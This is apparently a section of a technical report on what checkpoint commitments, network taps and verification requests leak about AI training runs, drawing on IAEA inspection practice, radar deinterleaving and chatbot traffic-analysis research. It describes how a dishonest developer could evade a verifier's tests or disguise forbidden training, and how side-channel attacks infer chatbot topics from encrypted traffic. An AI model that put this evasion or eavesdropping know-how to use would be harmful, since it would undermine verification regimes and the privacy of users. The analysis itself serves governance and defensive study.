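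How much the number of hashes reveals also depends on where the tap is placed. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) identifies the most practical position as between the data centre and the outside world, where taps would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. Baker and colleagues also consider taps on individual servers, which would record random samples of everything that enters or leaves the chips. Sampling would not hide a checkpoint either. If a tap hashed a random 1% of the groups, the upload would still produce about 42,000 hashes, with a sampling error of only about 0.5%.

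Taps around smaller groups of chips could show what kind of work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the connections of a group of chips (128, for example) so that it can send out a chatbot's answers but not the gradients that training requires. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that such limits separate the two kinds of work. A tap would not limit the connections, but its hash rate could also distinguish training from answering users.

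At Cankaya and colleagues' rates, 128 chips serving a chatbot would send out about 51 MB a second. If the same chips held one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model in training, they would need to share at least 810 GB of 16-bit gradients with the other copies at every step. With 7.2-second steps, that is about 112 GB a second, over 2,000 times the chatbot's traffic. The ratio falls to about fifty if the tap counts frames rather than bytes and the gradients travel in jumbo frames. Scher and Thiergart call advances in distributed training a core difficulty for verification. A developer whose copies exchanged updates only once every 2,000 steps could cut average traffic to about the chatbot's level, but each exchange would still appear as a burst.

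## Telling parallel projects apart

The logs in the earlier examples came from a single training run. A large developer may have several runs at once, for its next main model, a smaller version and a few experiments, and may send the commitments from all these runs to the Verifier through one server. An Observer who mistook the mixture for one run would get the step time, the number of restarts and the cluster size wrong. A rival would also like to know how many runs there are and which belong to the same project.

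### Keys, chains and labels

Signatures can separate the runs without any statistics, because anyone who checks a signature can also check which other records the same public key verifies. The result depends on who shares the key. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a prototype platform that trains models for its customers and issues a signed record of each job. One platform key signs every record, so the signatures don't separate one customer from another. They suggest that a production version could let each customer or project use its own key. Anyone who saw the records could then sort them by customer or project.

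Changing keys often doesn't necessarily hide who is signing. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that publishers of open models sign them with Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. The publisher creates a new key for each signature, but a certificate ties the key to an identity, such as a Google or Microsoft account. Sigstore then puts the certificate in a public log, modelled on the logs of web certificates. A certificate typically lasts ten minutes, so it also shows roughly when the model was signed.

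Liu and Sharma's system signs a record of every training step and uses each key only once, but each record also contains the public key for the next record and a hash of the previous one. An Observer that receives 10,000 of these records from two runs, mixed together, can use these links to separate them. It starts with the first record of one run, finds the record that contains its hash, and repeats this until the chain ends. The remaining records belong to the other run. This works even if the timing is irregular, but an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted messages cannot do it.

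A long-lived key signs the opening record of each chain. The verification procedure checks that this signature comes from a known build of the software, which suggests that many developers would share the key. If each developer had its own key instead, the signature might link all of that developer's runs.

Hashes from network taps have no such chain, but the Prover may label them in a manifest. Cankaya suggests two versions. The private manifest contains details such as a model's output tokens, and the Prover enters it only into the secure environment. The optional public manifest gives the Verifier a broad label for each range of hashes. If the label for a range of training hashes were just "checkpoint", the Verifier still couldn't tell which run they came from. A label like "checkpoint 212 of job A" would identify the run immediately.

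In one of Cankaya's examples, the manifest identifies a numbered file as the answer to a numbered request. If the numbers were consecutive, an Observer could work out how many requests were made between two points by subtracting the earlier number from the later one.

Without the public manifest, the Verifier has to challenge stretches of hashes long enough to contain whole files. The manifest's labels are only the Prover's claims, though. The secure environment can check the labels on the hashes the Verifier challenges, but an outside Observer has to trust the Prover.

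### Equal hashes

The Observer can link two runs that share a file if the developer adds no random number before hashing it. Suppose a developer starts a coding model from the 212th checkpoint of its main run. If the developer commits to the starting weights, the first hash of the coding run will match the 212th hash of the main run. The Observer then knows that the two runs are related and that they split at that checkpoint.

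*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* uses the same comparison for auditing. A trainer and an auditor each train the model and hash its weights after every epoch (one pass through the data). In the paper's illustration, the hashes match for two epochs and differ from the third epoch onward, which shows where the trainer departed from the agreed procedure. An Observer could compare two branches of a project in the same way, but only if the developer had eliminated hardware noise, which would otherwise make the hashes differ from the start.

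A copied checkpoint avoids this problem only if the copy is exact. If the coding run starts from the 16-bit weights and drops the optimiser's data, the file is different and so is its hash. The hashing library that Meiklejohn and colleagues released supports two hash functions and lets users choose the size of the chunks it cuts large files into, so even an exact copy can have a different hash.

Equal hashes could also show which chips work together. With the simultaneous snapshots described earlier, the run on 4,096 chips would produce 128 different hashes, each appearing 32 times. Suppose a second run used 1,024 chips, with the model split into 64 shards and 16 copies of each shard. The Observer would find another 64 hashes, each appearing 16 times, and could assign every chip to one of the two runs. If both runs had 32 copies, the Observer couldn't separate them by counting repetitions.

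On the platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built, each job's record includes hashes of the datasets and models. When one job continues from a model that another produced, that model's hash appears in both records. The paper proposes, as future work, linking records automatically into a full lineage to help auditors, but anyone with access to the published records could already search for matching hashes. A matching model hash is fairly strong evidence that two jobs are connected. A matching dataset hash is weaker evidence, because unrelated developers may well use the same public dataset.

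At a network tap, equal files would seldom give equal hashes, because the packet groups would normally divide two copies of a file differently.

A developer can remove the links between equal files with a salt, a long random number that it adds to the data before hashing. For a checkpoint $W$ and two different salts $r_1$ and $r_2$, the commitments are

$$c_1 = H(r_1 \,\|\, W), \qquad c_2 = H(r_2 \,\|\, W)$$

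where $\|$ means that one piece of data follows the other. The two values look unrelated even though the checkpoint is the same. The developer stores each salt and hands it over with the checkpoint if the Verifier issues a challenge. With 32-byte salts, this takes only 12,800 bytes for 400 checkpoints.

The developer needs a new salt for every commitment, since with a single company-wide salt, identical files would again produce identical commitments. It also has to keep the salts secret. Otherwise, if it later released the model, anyone could hash the released file with each salt and find the matching commitment. Salting also hides the links between runs from the Verifier, which would have to use the secure environment to confirm that one run started from another's checkpoint.

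Liu and Sharma add a secret, constantly changing value to their commitments, which acts as a salt, so two runs that start from the same weights look unrelated. But the certificate also contains simpler hashes of short stretches of the training text (32 tokens each in their code example), so that a website can look for text from known datasets. The formula for these hashes contains no secret, so if two runs used the same formula and trained on the same text in the same order, an Observer would see the same sequence of hashes in both.

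Salting those hashes would defeat their purpose. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a different kind of commitment that lets a developer prove whether an item is in the training data without revealing anything about the others.

### Separating two runs by their timing

Suppose the developer salts every hash, uses one key for everything and provides no manifest, so the Observer has only the arrival times. Run A sends a hash every 30 minutes from 09:00, and run B sends one every 42 minutes from 09:10. The first eight hashes in the mixed stream arrive at 09:00, 09:10, 09:30, 09:52, 10:00, 10:30, 10:34 and 11:00. The gaps are 10, 20, 22, 8, 30, 4 and 26 minutes, which don't show either pattern clearly.

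The patterns appear if the Observer measures the time from each hash to every later one, not just the next. Over 24 hours, run A sends 48 hashes and run B sends 35. The table shows how often each time difference occurs.

| Minutes between two hashes | Pairs in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 30 | 47 |
| 42 | 34 |
| 60 | 46 |
| 84 | 33 |
| Any other difference under 90 | 0, 6 or 7 |

The differences of 30 and 42 minutes stand out, and those of 60 and 84 are just twice as long. The Observer looks for an unbroken series of hashes 30 minutes apart, finds one that starts at 09:00, and removes it. The remaining 35 hashes are exactly 42 minutes apart. The Observer can then estimate step times and restarts for each run separately.

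Military receivers face the same problem, which engineers call deinterleaving, when they pick up pulses from several radars at once. *Blind Deinterleaving of Signals in Time Series* (2020) explains that each radar usually has a characteristic interval between pulses, and mentions separation methods based on histograms, which are counts like those in the table. *Deinterleaving Finite Memory Processes via Penalized Maximum Likelihood* (2011) treats the problem more generally and lists computer forensics among its applications.

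Radar receivers have an advantage because they also measure the frequency, width and direction of each pulse, and a salted hash has no comparable features. The closest equivalent would be the number of hashes that arrive together, which would help distinguish two runs if one sent 128 at a time and the other sent 64.

This difference limits what the Observer can borrow from the radar literature. *Deinterleaving of Discrete Renewal Process Mixtures with Application to Electronic Support Measures* (2024) proves that its method finds the correct grouping given enough data. But the proof assumes that no two sources share a symbol, such as a radio frequency, and according to the paper, real transmitters sometimes do. *Deinterleaving Finite Memory Processes via Penalized Maximum Likelihood* makes the same assumption. If each run sends single salted hashes of equal length, all runs share one symbol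 and neither proof applies.

### Irregular timing and more runs

Small variations in timing have little effect on the count. If the intervals in the example vary with a standard deviation of one minute, the Observer can count all differences between 28 and 32 minutes. This range would contain about 45 pairs of successive hashes from run A and only nine accidental pairs made up of one hash from each run. But with a standard deviation of six minutes, the peaks at 30 and 42 minutes merge into one broad bump, and the Observer can no longer tell from the count that there are two runs. In the radar tests in *Representation and De-interleaving of Mixtures of Hidden Markov Processes* (2024), accuracy likewise fell as the pulse timing became less regular, even though the method also used radio frequency.

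Timing errors can also build up. If each interval varies independently by about a minute, run A will typically be about seven minutes off its original schedule after a day. A crash also shifts every later hash. The Observer therefore has to follow each series from one hash to the next, and may confuse two runs when their hashes arrive close together.

Additional runs cause more trouble because the number of accidental pairs grows quickly. The next table assumes that every run sends 40 hashes a day and that the run being sought has an interval of 36 minutes, with a standard deviation of one minute. The last column shows how much the number of accidental pairs would typically vary by chance.

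| Runs in the stream | Pairs from the run in question | Accidental pairs | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 37 | 89 | 9 |
| 20 | 37 | 1,690 | 41 |

With five runs, 37 extra pairs are still noticeable, but with twenty they are smaller than the chance variation. A month of data would make them noticeable again, because the genuine pairs would increase thirtyfold and the chance variation only about fivefold. But the run would have to keep the same interval all month, and no other run could have a similar one. If the intervals of twenty runs were spread between 25 and 50 minutes, neighbouring ones would be only about 1.3 minutes apart, hardly more than the variation within a single run. A mixture of very many independent runs looks much like random arrivals, however regular each run is.

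Even two perfectly regular runs can look like one if they have the same interval, which is plausible because developers like round numbers. Suppose hashes arrive at five and forty minutes past every hour. They could come from two runs that each save hourly, or from one that alternates between intervals of 35 and 25 minutes. If a crash stopped the hashes at five past for nine hours while the others continued, the Observer could be fairly sure there were two runs.

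### Published run records

Some proposed public records would make most of this analysis unnecessary. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers attach signed claims about training to the models they distribute. The claims include the start and end times of the run, a checksum of the training log and hashes of the resulting files. Suppose one developer's claims show three runs, dated 1 March to 10 April, 15 March to 2 April, and 5 to 20 April. Anyone could see that the first run overlapped with the second from 15 March to 2 April and with the third from 5 to 10 April. The claims also identify the training code and its version, and two runs with the same code probably belong to the same project.

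The proposal includes only a hash of the chip type and software versions. Without a salt, the hash offers little protection, because an observer could guess the few likely combinations. Two runs on the same kind of machine with the same software would also have the same hash.

A developer could leave fields out, but under the proposal a customer's system checks the claims before admitting a model and quarantines the model if the evidence is insufficient. The proposal comes from a position paper, which does not test how often this would happen. The claims would also cover only models that a developer passes on to others, so a secret or abandoned run would not appear.

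The public leaderboard for *Training Witnesses* could reveal runs that are still in progress. Developers register each run under an "owner/model" name and stream its certificate to the website, which displays any known datasets it recognises and the percentage of text it has identified. An observer could count an owner's simultaneous runs from the certificates' opening timestamps and the arrival of new records. The count would be a minimum, since developers join the leaderboard voluntarily.

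| Information | Signed claims of Tan and colleagues | Leaderboard of Liu and Sharma | How a developer could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | Published | Start in the opening record, end from the last record | Omit it from the claims and risk quarantine, or store the certificate and upload it later |
| Developer | Identity of the signer | Part of the run's name | Use a separate account for each project |
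| Training data | Dataset names, versions or hashes | Names of recognised datasets and share of text identified | Omit it from the claims, or use data that the site does not recognise |
| Training procedure | Code version, with some settings hashed | Hash only | Omit the code version, or salt the hashes |

Unrecognised data is not named on the leaderboard, but readers can learn that a run used some. The developer cannot leave out the links between records, because the verifier would reject the certificate. But the developer could register each run under a different owner, which would make one company's five projects look like they belonged to five companies, unless the runs shared training text.

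## What verification requests and answers give away

The timing and number of the Verifier's requests depend on whether it is taking a routine sample, responding to an event such as the end of a training run, or following up on a suspicion.

Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checks the nuclear facilities that states have declared, and investigates undeclared sites when its own information or a tip from a national intelligence agency points to one.

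| Reason for the request | What its date can show | What the number of requests can show |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sample | Little, if the date is random | How much there is to sample, if the sample grows with it |
| Event, such as the end of a run | When the event happened | How many such events there were |
| Suspicion | When the Verifier received a tip or noticed a problem | How widely it is looking |

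The timing of a check can reveal roughly how many chips a training run uses. Some of the rules Shavit considers would apply only after a run had used a set amount of computation. Suppose reaching $10^{25}$ operations triggers a check, and the check comes 29 days after training began. If each chip averages $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the run must be using about 10,000 chips. If the check came two days late, this estimate would be only 7% too low.

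Checks prompted by suspicion stand out against a regular routine. If a Verifier inspects 50 of a company's chips every month and then inspects 90, the extra 40 look like an investigation. In Shavit's design, a failed audit leads to an investigation, so a burst of requests soon after an audit could reveal the failure even if the verdict stayed secret. A rival still couldn't be sure that the company cheated, since Cankaya lists technical faults among the possible causes of a failed recomputation.

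The Prover can learn about the Verifier from these requests too. Shavit expects Verifiers to keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. If a Verifier challenged only the four checkpoints around one change in the training data, the Prover could guess which test the Verifier had used to choose them, and a dishonest Prover could evade that test next time.

### Working back from the number of inspections

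The number of routine inspections can reveal how many chips a company owns. Under Shavit's on-chip logging, the Verifier inspects enough chips to have a chosen probability $p$ of catching a forbidden run of $H$ operations within $T_m$ days of its end. Let $C$ be the number of chips the company owns, $a$ the number of operations each can perform in a day, and $f$ the average number of snapshots per chip per day. If the run would need only a small share of the company's chips, Shavit's formula gives roughly this many inspections a year:

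$$n \approx \frac{365\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p}}{\frac{H}{a}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)}\;C$$

For a fixed run size, detection probability and type of chip, the number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips. One of Shavit's examples is a projected one-trillion-parameter model that would take 1.47 million days to train on a single H100. To catch such a run within 30 days with 90% probability, the Verifier would inspect 60 chips a year for an owner of 100,000 chips and 6,020 for an owner of 10 million. A reader who saw a published figure of 600 inspections a year could therefore infer that the owner has about one million chips.

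The proportion is less exact for the smallest owner, because finishing the run in 30 days would use about half of its 100,000 chips. For that owner, the full formula gives about 45 inspections instead of the 60 in Shavit's table. For an owner with one million chips, it gives about 590, so the estimate based on 600 inspections holds.

An Observer who assumes the wrong rules can be far off, though. The next table applies different assumptions to the same 600 inspections.

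| Assumption behind the 600 inspections | Chips implied |
|---|---|
| One-trillion-parameter run, 90% detection, H100 chips | 1 million |
| The same, with 99% detection | 500,000 |
| The same as the first row, with chips three times as fast | 330,000 |
| A run of about $10^{25}$ operations, 90% detection, H100 chips | 78,000 |

A treaty would probably state the run size and the detection probability, so the speed of the chips may be the main unknown. The number of inspections measures total computing power, which is the same in the first and third rows, more directly than it measures the number of chips. Comparing two years needs even less information. If the number of inspections rose from 600 to 900 under unchanged rules, the company's computing power grew by about half.

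These figures count inspected chips, not visits. An inspector could check a month's 50 chips in one trip, and someone watching the gate would then see twelve visits a year whether the company owned one million chips or two. Shavit also allows the Prover to send chips to a neutral site, where the size of the shipments might reveal how many chips were inspected.

Audits of network taps don't have this problem. Detecting 0.1% misreporting takes 3,200 challenges however many records there are, so the number of challenges doesn't reveal the size of the data centre. But 0.1% of the work is equivalent to 10,000 chips for an owner of 10 million, and only 100 chips for an owner of 100,000. A Verifier who wants to catch runs of the same absolute size everywhere has to check larger owners more often, so the number of checks then indicates an owner's size.

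### Requests at milestones and at random

An Observer who watches checkpoint hashes may need two or three days to tell the end of a run from a pause. If the Verifier always audited a run within a day of its end, the Observer could tell from a single request that the run had ended. An Observer could discover this habit from past runs. Suppose requests come once every 20 days on average, and after each of three earlier runs a request arrived within two days of the last hash. Random requests would produce this pattern only about one time in a thousand. Once the habit was known, someone who could see the requests but not the hashes could also date the end of each run.

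Challenges would reveal even more if the Verifier sent one a few minutes after each checkpoint hash arrived. An eavesdropper on the link that carries them could then measure the checkpoint interval without access to the commitments.

An Observer learns nothing about a run from the date of a random request, as long as requests continue when no run is under way. Suppose instead that the Verifier sends requests only during training, on average once every four days. In a forty-day run, the first request would come about four days after the start and the last about four days before the end. An Observer could add eight days to the time between the first and last requests and usually estimate the length of the run to within about a week.

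Surprise matters more for some checks than for others. A Prover that knew the date of a chip inspection or memory test could prepare for it. A Prover that has already committed to its checkpoints cannot change them, so it gains little from knowing the date of an audit, provided it can't predict which checkpoints the Verifier will choose. Shavit's design accordingly has the two sides bring hashes and files to the secure environment at agreed intervals. Cankaya's lets the Verifier challenge old records for as long as the Prover stores them. Neither design needs to tie audits to milestones, although a rule requiring approval before a model's release would tie them to the release.

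The Verifier's choice of which records to check can also reveal information. Shavit notes that the Prover may have to disclose how far apart successive sets of weights are, so that the Verifier can decide which parts of a run to check. If the Verifier preferred stretches in which the weights had changed unusually fast, anyone who saw the list of challenged hashes could work out where those stretches were, and one of them might be the start of a new training stage. Choosing at random would avoid this.

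### What the answers show

The time between a challenge and its verdict depends partly on how much computation the secure environment has to repeat. If it has $N_a$ chips of the same type as the original cluster and takes $t_a$ hours to repeat a stretch that originally took $\Delta$ hours, the original cluster had roughly

$$N \approx \frac{N_a t_a}{\Delta}$$

chips. Suppose 128 chips take 96 hours to repeat a three-hour stretch. That is 12,288 chip-hours, which implies a cluster of 4,096. This estimate doesn't depend on a failure rate from another cluster, as counting restarts does. But small clusters often lose less time to communication. If each chip in the secure environment did 20% more useful work, the repeat would take 80 hours, and the Observer would estimate only about 3,400 chips. Waiting for files or for an earlier audit to finish would push the estimate up instead.

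How quickly the Prover responds can show how it keeps its records. Cankaya lets the Prover either store the original network traffic or regenerate it when the Verifier asks. Stored traffic would usually arrive sooner, so a consistent difference in delay between recent and old traffic might show how long the Prover stores it.

A request for postponement may be more revealing than an ordinary delay. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, so an honest Prover has a strong reason not to ask for extra time without good cause. Suppose a developer accepts every chip inspection for six months, then asks to postpone all those due between 5 and 12 April. In synchronous training, removing one chip can stop thousands of others, so a rival might suspect that an important run was nearly finished. The reason could also be building work or a shortage of staff.

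Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of unsuccessful audit. If the Prover cannot produce data that matches a commitment, it fails the audit outright. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different result, the two sides investigate. If the computers inside the secure environment produce different results from one another, no verdict leaves the environment and the mismatch triggers an investigation.

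An Observer who knows which records are missing can look for a pattern in their dates. If they all come from one afternoon, a storage failure is a plausible explanation. If the Prover can never produce anything older than 60 days, it probably deletes its records after that time.

A dishonest Verifier could also leak secrets by blocking verdicts. Its computer inside the secure environment has access to the Prover's models and data, and could deliberately give a wrong result to prevent a verdict. Cankaya says that each such fault can leak one bit, warns that even a few bits leaving the secure environment could matter, and proposes an agreed limit on the fault rate. The leak could be larger if the Verifier sees which challenges fail, because their positions also carry information. With 3,200 challenges and a limit of five faults, there are about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ possible patterns, enough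 to convey 51 bits. That is tiny compared with a model, but it could encode the model's number of parameters and training tokens to several digits.

Some tests rely on response time. In a memory challenge, the Verifier asks a machine for data that the Prover claims to hold there. Reading it from the machine's memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes one to two microseconds. The response time therefore shows where the data is, and the Prover cannot disguise it without defeating the test. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish servers over a network.

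The Verifier can also require the Prover to wipe a machine by filling its memory with random data. This would take tens of minutes for a group of a few hundred chips. If the data arrived at 50 GB a second for 20 minutes, an eavesdropper could infer that the machines had about 60 TB of memory, and would know they had stopped their normal work.

### How nuclear inspectors schedule visits

The IAEA faces a similar scheduling problem at uranium enrichment plants, where centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 and can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material. Uranium enters and leaves in large cylinders, so inspectors can check what passes through without learning how the centrifuges work.

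*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the arrangement that the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and six countries agreed in 1983. Operators had to admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls within two hours, even without advance notice. For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the usual measure of enrichment capacity), the parties expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside. Because these ranges covered a whole class of plants, the number of visits revealed little about any one of them.

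Boyer and colleagues propose replacing the monthly scheduled visits with random ones. Each day the operator would enter its records in a "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, open the mailbox and compare that day's entries with the cylinders on site. The operator would have to submit its records before it knew whether anyone would check them, which is also the purpose of a checkpoint commitment. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (Fishbone and colleagues, 1995) describes a trial of this approach at a plant that makes reactor fuel.

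Random visits work only if the cylinders are still there when the inspector arrives, so the operator has to hold them for an agreed time. The first two columns below show the combinations Boyer and colleagues calculate for a 1,000-tonne plant. The last column applies the same holding times to a developer that saves a 5.67 TB checkpoint every three hours.

| Random inspections a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder | Checkpoints stored for the same time |
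|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 1,450 TB |
| 10 | 20 | 910 TB |
| 14 | 14 | 640 TB |
| 18 | 11 | 500 TB |

They think 10 to 14 inspections would suit both sides. Under the older system, with a nominal holding time of 30 days, operators sometimes asked the IAEA to come early so that they could ship fuel to a customer on schedule. Anyone who learned of such a request would know that a delivery was due. A developer might likewise ask for an early audit so that it could delete old checkpoints, and a rival might infer that the developer needed the disk space for a new run.

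An outsider who knew the detection target could also work out a plant's capacity from the number of random inspections, as with Shavit's chip inspections. In an example from Boyer and colleagues, an operator secretly using 20% of a 1,000-tonne plant's capacity would need 19 days to produce 75 kg of undeclared uranium-235 in low-enriched form, the amount the IAEA aims to detect within a year. The IAEA would need 13 random inspections a year for an even chance of catching the operator. At a plant twice as large, 20% of capacity would produce 75 kg in about ten days, and the IAEA would need 24 inspections a year.

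### Continuous monitoring and production secrets

More recently, inspectors have turned to continuous monitoring to reduce visits. Sensors under each cylinder record its weight as it fills or empties, and these records could also reveal how much the plant produces and how its centrifuges perform. *Using Process Load Cell Information for IAEA Safeguards at Enrichment Plants* lists the questions this raises, including which sensitive data inspectors need, when they take custody of it and how much may leave the site.

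Orano, which operates the Georges Besse II plant in France, began working on these questions with the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA in 2008. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) reports that the parties agreed inspectors would receive weight data at a limited frequency, now every ten minutes, instead of reading the sensors directly. The limit was meant to protect commercial information and the centrifuge technology. The IAEA has used the system since November 2020. It no longer makes scheduled monthly inspections or requires the operator to hold cylinders for them, but it still makes unannounced visits. Its inspectors now spend 60% fewer days at the plant.

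Inspectors could probably manage with less frequent data. In *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*, Garner and Whitaker simulated a plant of 4,000 tonnes that handles about 2,150 cylinders a year. The inspectors' accounts would be wrong by 3,563 kg of uranium-235 a year with one reading a day, but by only 37 kg with one every three hours, which is below the 75 kg threshold. If the hoses attached to a cylinder added 7 kg to its weight, however, the errors would grow sharply even with frequent readings. Garner and Whitaker suggest taking an extra reading whenever the door of a filling station opens or closes.

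These extra readings could reveal the plant's production to an eavesdropper because their number would rise and fall with it, whereas readings at fixed intervals produce the same number of messages however busy the plant is. If each cylinder caused at least two door readings, the plant in the simulation would send about 4,300 extra messages a year. Similarly, checkpoints saved after a fixed number of steps become more frequent when training speeds up, while those saved at fixed times do not.

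The French system also made one part of the inspectors' work less dependent on production. Inspectors previously took a random sample of the cylinders, and Vial and colleagues note that the effort varied with how much uranium passed through the plant. Inspectors now make a smaller, fixed number of radiation measurements to check the quality of the automatic data, so an outsider could no longer infer changes in output from the number of measurements. The inspectors themselves still receive detailed production data from the sensors. Even the dates of the data remain sensitive, and Vial and colleagues hide the period covered in an illustration of the plant's uranium accounts to protect confidentiality.

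## Measured leakage in comparable encrypted systems

The estimates so far come from calculations, but researchers have measured similar leaks in other encrypted systems, including chatbots, public logs of web certificates and the networks that connect chips during training. None of the experiments below used checkpoint commitments, so their results apply only partly to training verification.

### Encrypted chatbot traffic

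Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption barely changes a message's length, so an eavesdropper can measure the length of each piece and the time between pieces.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted answers are enough to recognise a sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers chose the question of whether money laundering is legal and had a language model phrase it in 100 ways. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing, and tested them on phrasings the classifiers had not seen.

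Their score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The attack scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and 71% on the most resistant one. The paper's text reports scores above 98% for 17 models, but its table shows those 17 only above 97%.

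A real eavesdropper would see far more unrelated conversations than this test included, so McDonald and Bar Or project their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the topic. They find that for 17 models an attacker could catch 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise a conservative reading, and the size of the test set supports that caution. At 50% recall, four models share a projected precision of 10.5%, which is what one false alarm among about 2,350 unrelated conversations would produce, so the test set probably contained about that many. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,350 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 780. At that rate, an attacker who caught 20% of the target conversations would get about 64 false alarms for each one caught, and the precision would be 1.5% instead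 of 100%.

A rival that watches training logs for rare events has the same problem. Suppose it checks the logs of 20 developers every day for the start of a large run, and its test gives a false alarm 1% of the time. It would get 73 false alarms a year, probably more than the number of real starts. But a training run lasts much longer than a conversation, so the rival can wait for more evidence. If it required the same sign three days in a row and the errors were independent, it would expect a false alarm about once in 140 years. In practice the errors would often be related, because whatever misled the test one day might still be present the next.

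### How much timing shows without sizes

Later work has tried to infer more than the topic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues ran ten open models on their own server and sent each one 60 questions, repeating each question 100 times, to produce 60,000 encrypted conversations. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It could also distinguish two models built on the same base model, because further training had changed how one of them answers.

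They also recorded 2,838 runs in which several AI agents worked together on a task, such as fixing a bug or analysing a contract. The classifier identified which of ten types of task the agents were working on with up to 90.7% accuracy.

Much of this accuracy comes from the sizes of packets and packet bursts. An Observer who sees only single hashes would have no such sizes. Both papers also tested classifiers that did not use sizes, and those results are a better guide to what a commitment log might reveal.

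| What the classifier had to recognise | Guessing | All features | Without sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering questions to Mistral Large | About 50% | 99.9% | 64% |
| Money-laundering questions to GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service | About 50% | 90% | 85% |
| One of ten models | 10% | 96% | 67% |
| One of six types of question, from the answer alone | 17% | 67% | 55% |
| One of ten tasks for a team of agents | 10% | 85–86% | 54–59% |

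The first two rows use McDonald and Bar Or's combined score, and the others use accuracy. In the last row, the results without sizes also use the direction and order of the packets. Timing alone gave results well above guessing in most cases, but its value varied widely between models.

Pouryousef and colleagues also did not measure how often the classifier would wrongly attribute another model's traffic to one of the ten, a false alarm that would matter to a rival. Every conversation came from one of the ten models, and the classifier had no option for "none of these". Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92% with twenty. The researchers also ran the models locally, so the timing probably had less random delay than it would on the public internet.

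In their tests, agents worked either under a central planner or in direct contact with all the other agents. A classifier trained and tested on the same arrangement was 83% accurate, but one trained on one arrangement and tested on the other was only 52% accurate. A rival that had learned to read one developer's commitments might likewise do much worse with another's, just as a failure rate from one cluster gives poor estimates for another. Accuracy fell less when the classifier saw only a single agent's traffic. It still identified the team's task 67% or 78% of the time, depending on the arrangement.

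Other attacks have had mixed results. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed 27% of a chatbot's responses from the lengths of the encrypted pieces and inferred the topic of 53%. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 methods on AI agents' traffic and found they often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary work. This matters for verification because a dishonest Prover would try to make forbidden training look like something else.

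The main obstacle to applying these attacks to training logs is the lack of examples. McDonald and Bar Or collected up to 10,000 conversations about one topic for each model. The fifty-day training run described earlier produces only 400 checkpoint hashes, and a developer may have trained just a handful of comparable models, which is too little data for a classifier to learn much. The methods in the earlier sections need fewer examples because they use known relationships, such as the one between checkpoint intervals and step time. An Observer may also know which chips the developer bought and can watch a run for months. The chatbot experiments therefore support the general idea that message timing reveals facts about a hidden computation, but their accuracy figures do not apply to training logs.

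### Network traffic during training

The measurements closest to training verification come from a cloud platform that rents out chips. The operator needs to find out why training jobs slow down, but its customers don't tell it how they have set those jobs up. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the cause from records kept by network switches. Each record gives the start time, duration, size, sender and recipient of a data transfer, but not its contents.

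The system first identifies separate jobs by grouping GPUs that exchange data. GPUs inside one server can communicate without crossing a switch, so the system also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the users.

The system next determines how each job divides its model. When successive layers are on different machines, the machines send each other data in transfers of the same size throughout a step. When machines hold copies of the same part of the model, they exchange much more data at the end of each step, in transfers of varying sizes. The system classified every connection correctly in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs. With only one minute of data and without a final correction that compares related connections, it misclassified 4% of connections.

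Finally, it uses the end-of-step exchanges to reconstruct the timing of the run. On a job with 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timing was within 0.3% of the software's own logs, or about 0.02 seconds for a 7.2-second step.

These samples are small, and all the test jobs came from the platform's internal users. Even with no errors in 19 jobs, the true error rate could be as high as 15%. Jiang and colleagues report that engineers confirmed most of the slowdowns the system flagged, but do not give a false-alarm rate.

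The results show that a cloud host may not need commitments to learn a customer's step time or how the customer divides its model. They are weaker evidence of what a Verifier could infer, because the system separates jobs perfectly by observing which GPUs communicate, and a server that forwards every project's hashes hides this from the Verifier. The Verifier's view would be closer to the host's if it tapped the cluster's internal network and could count the hashes from each link.

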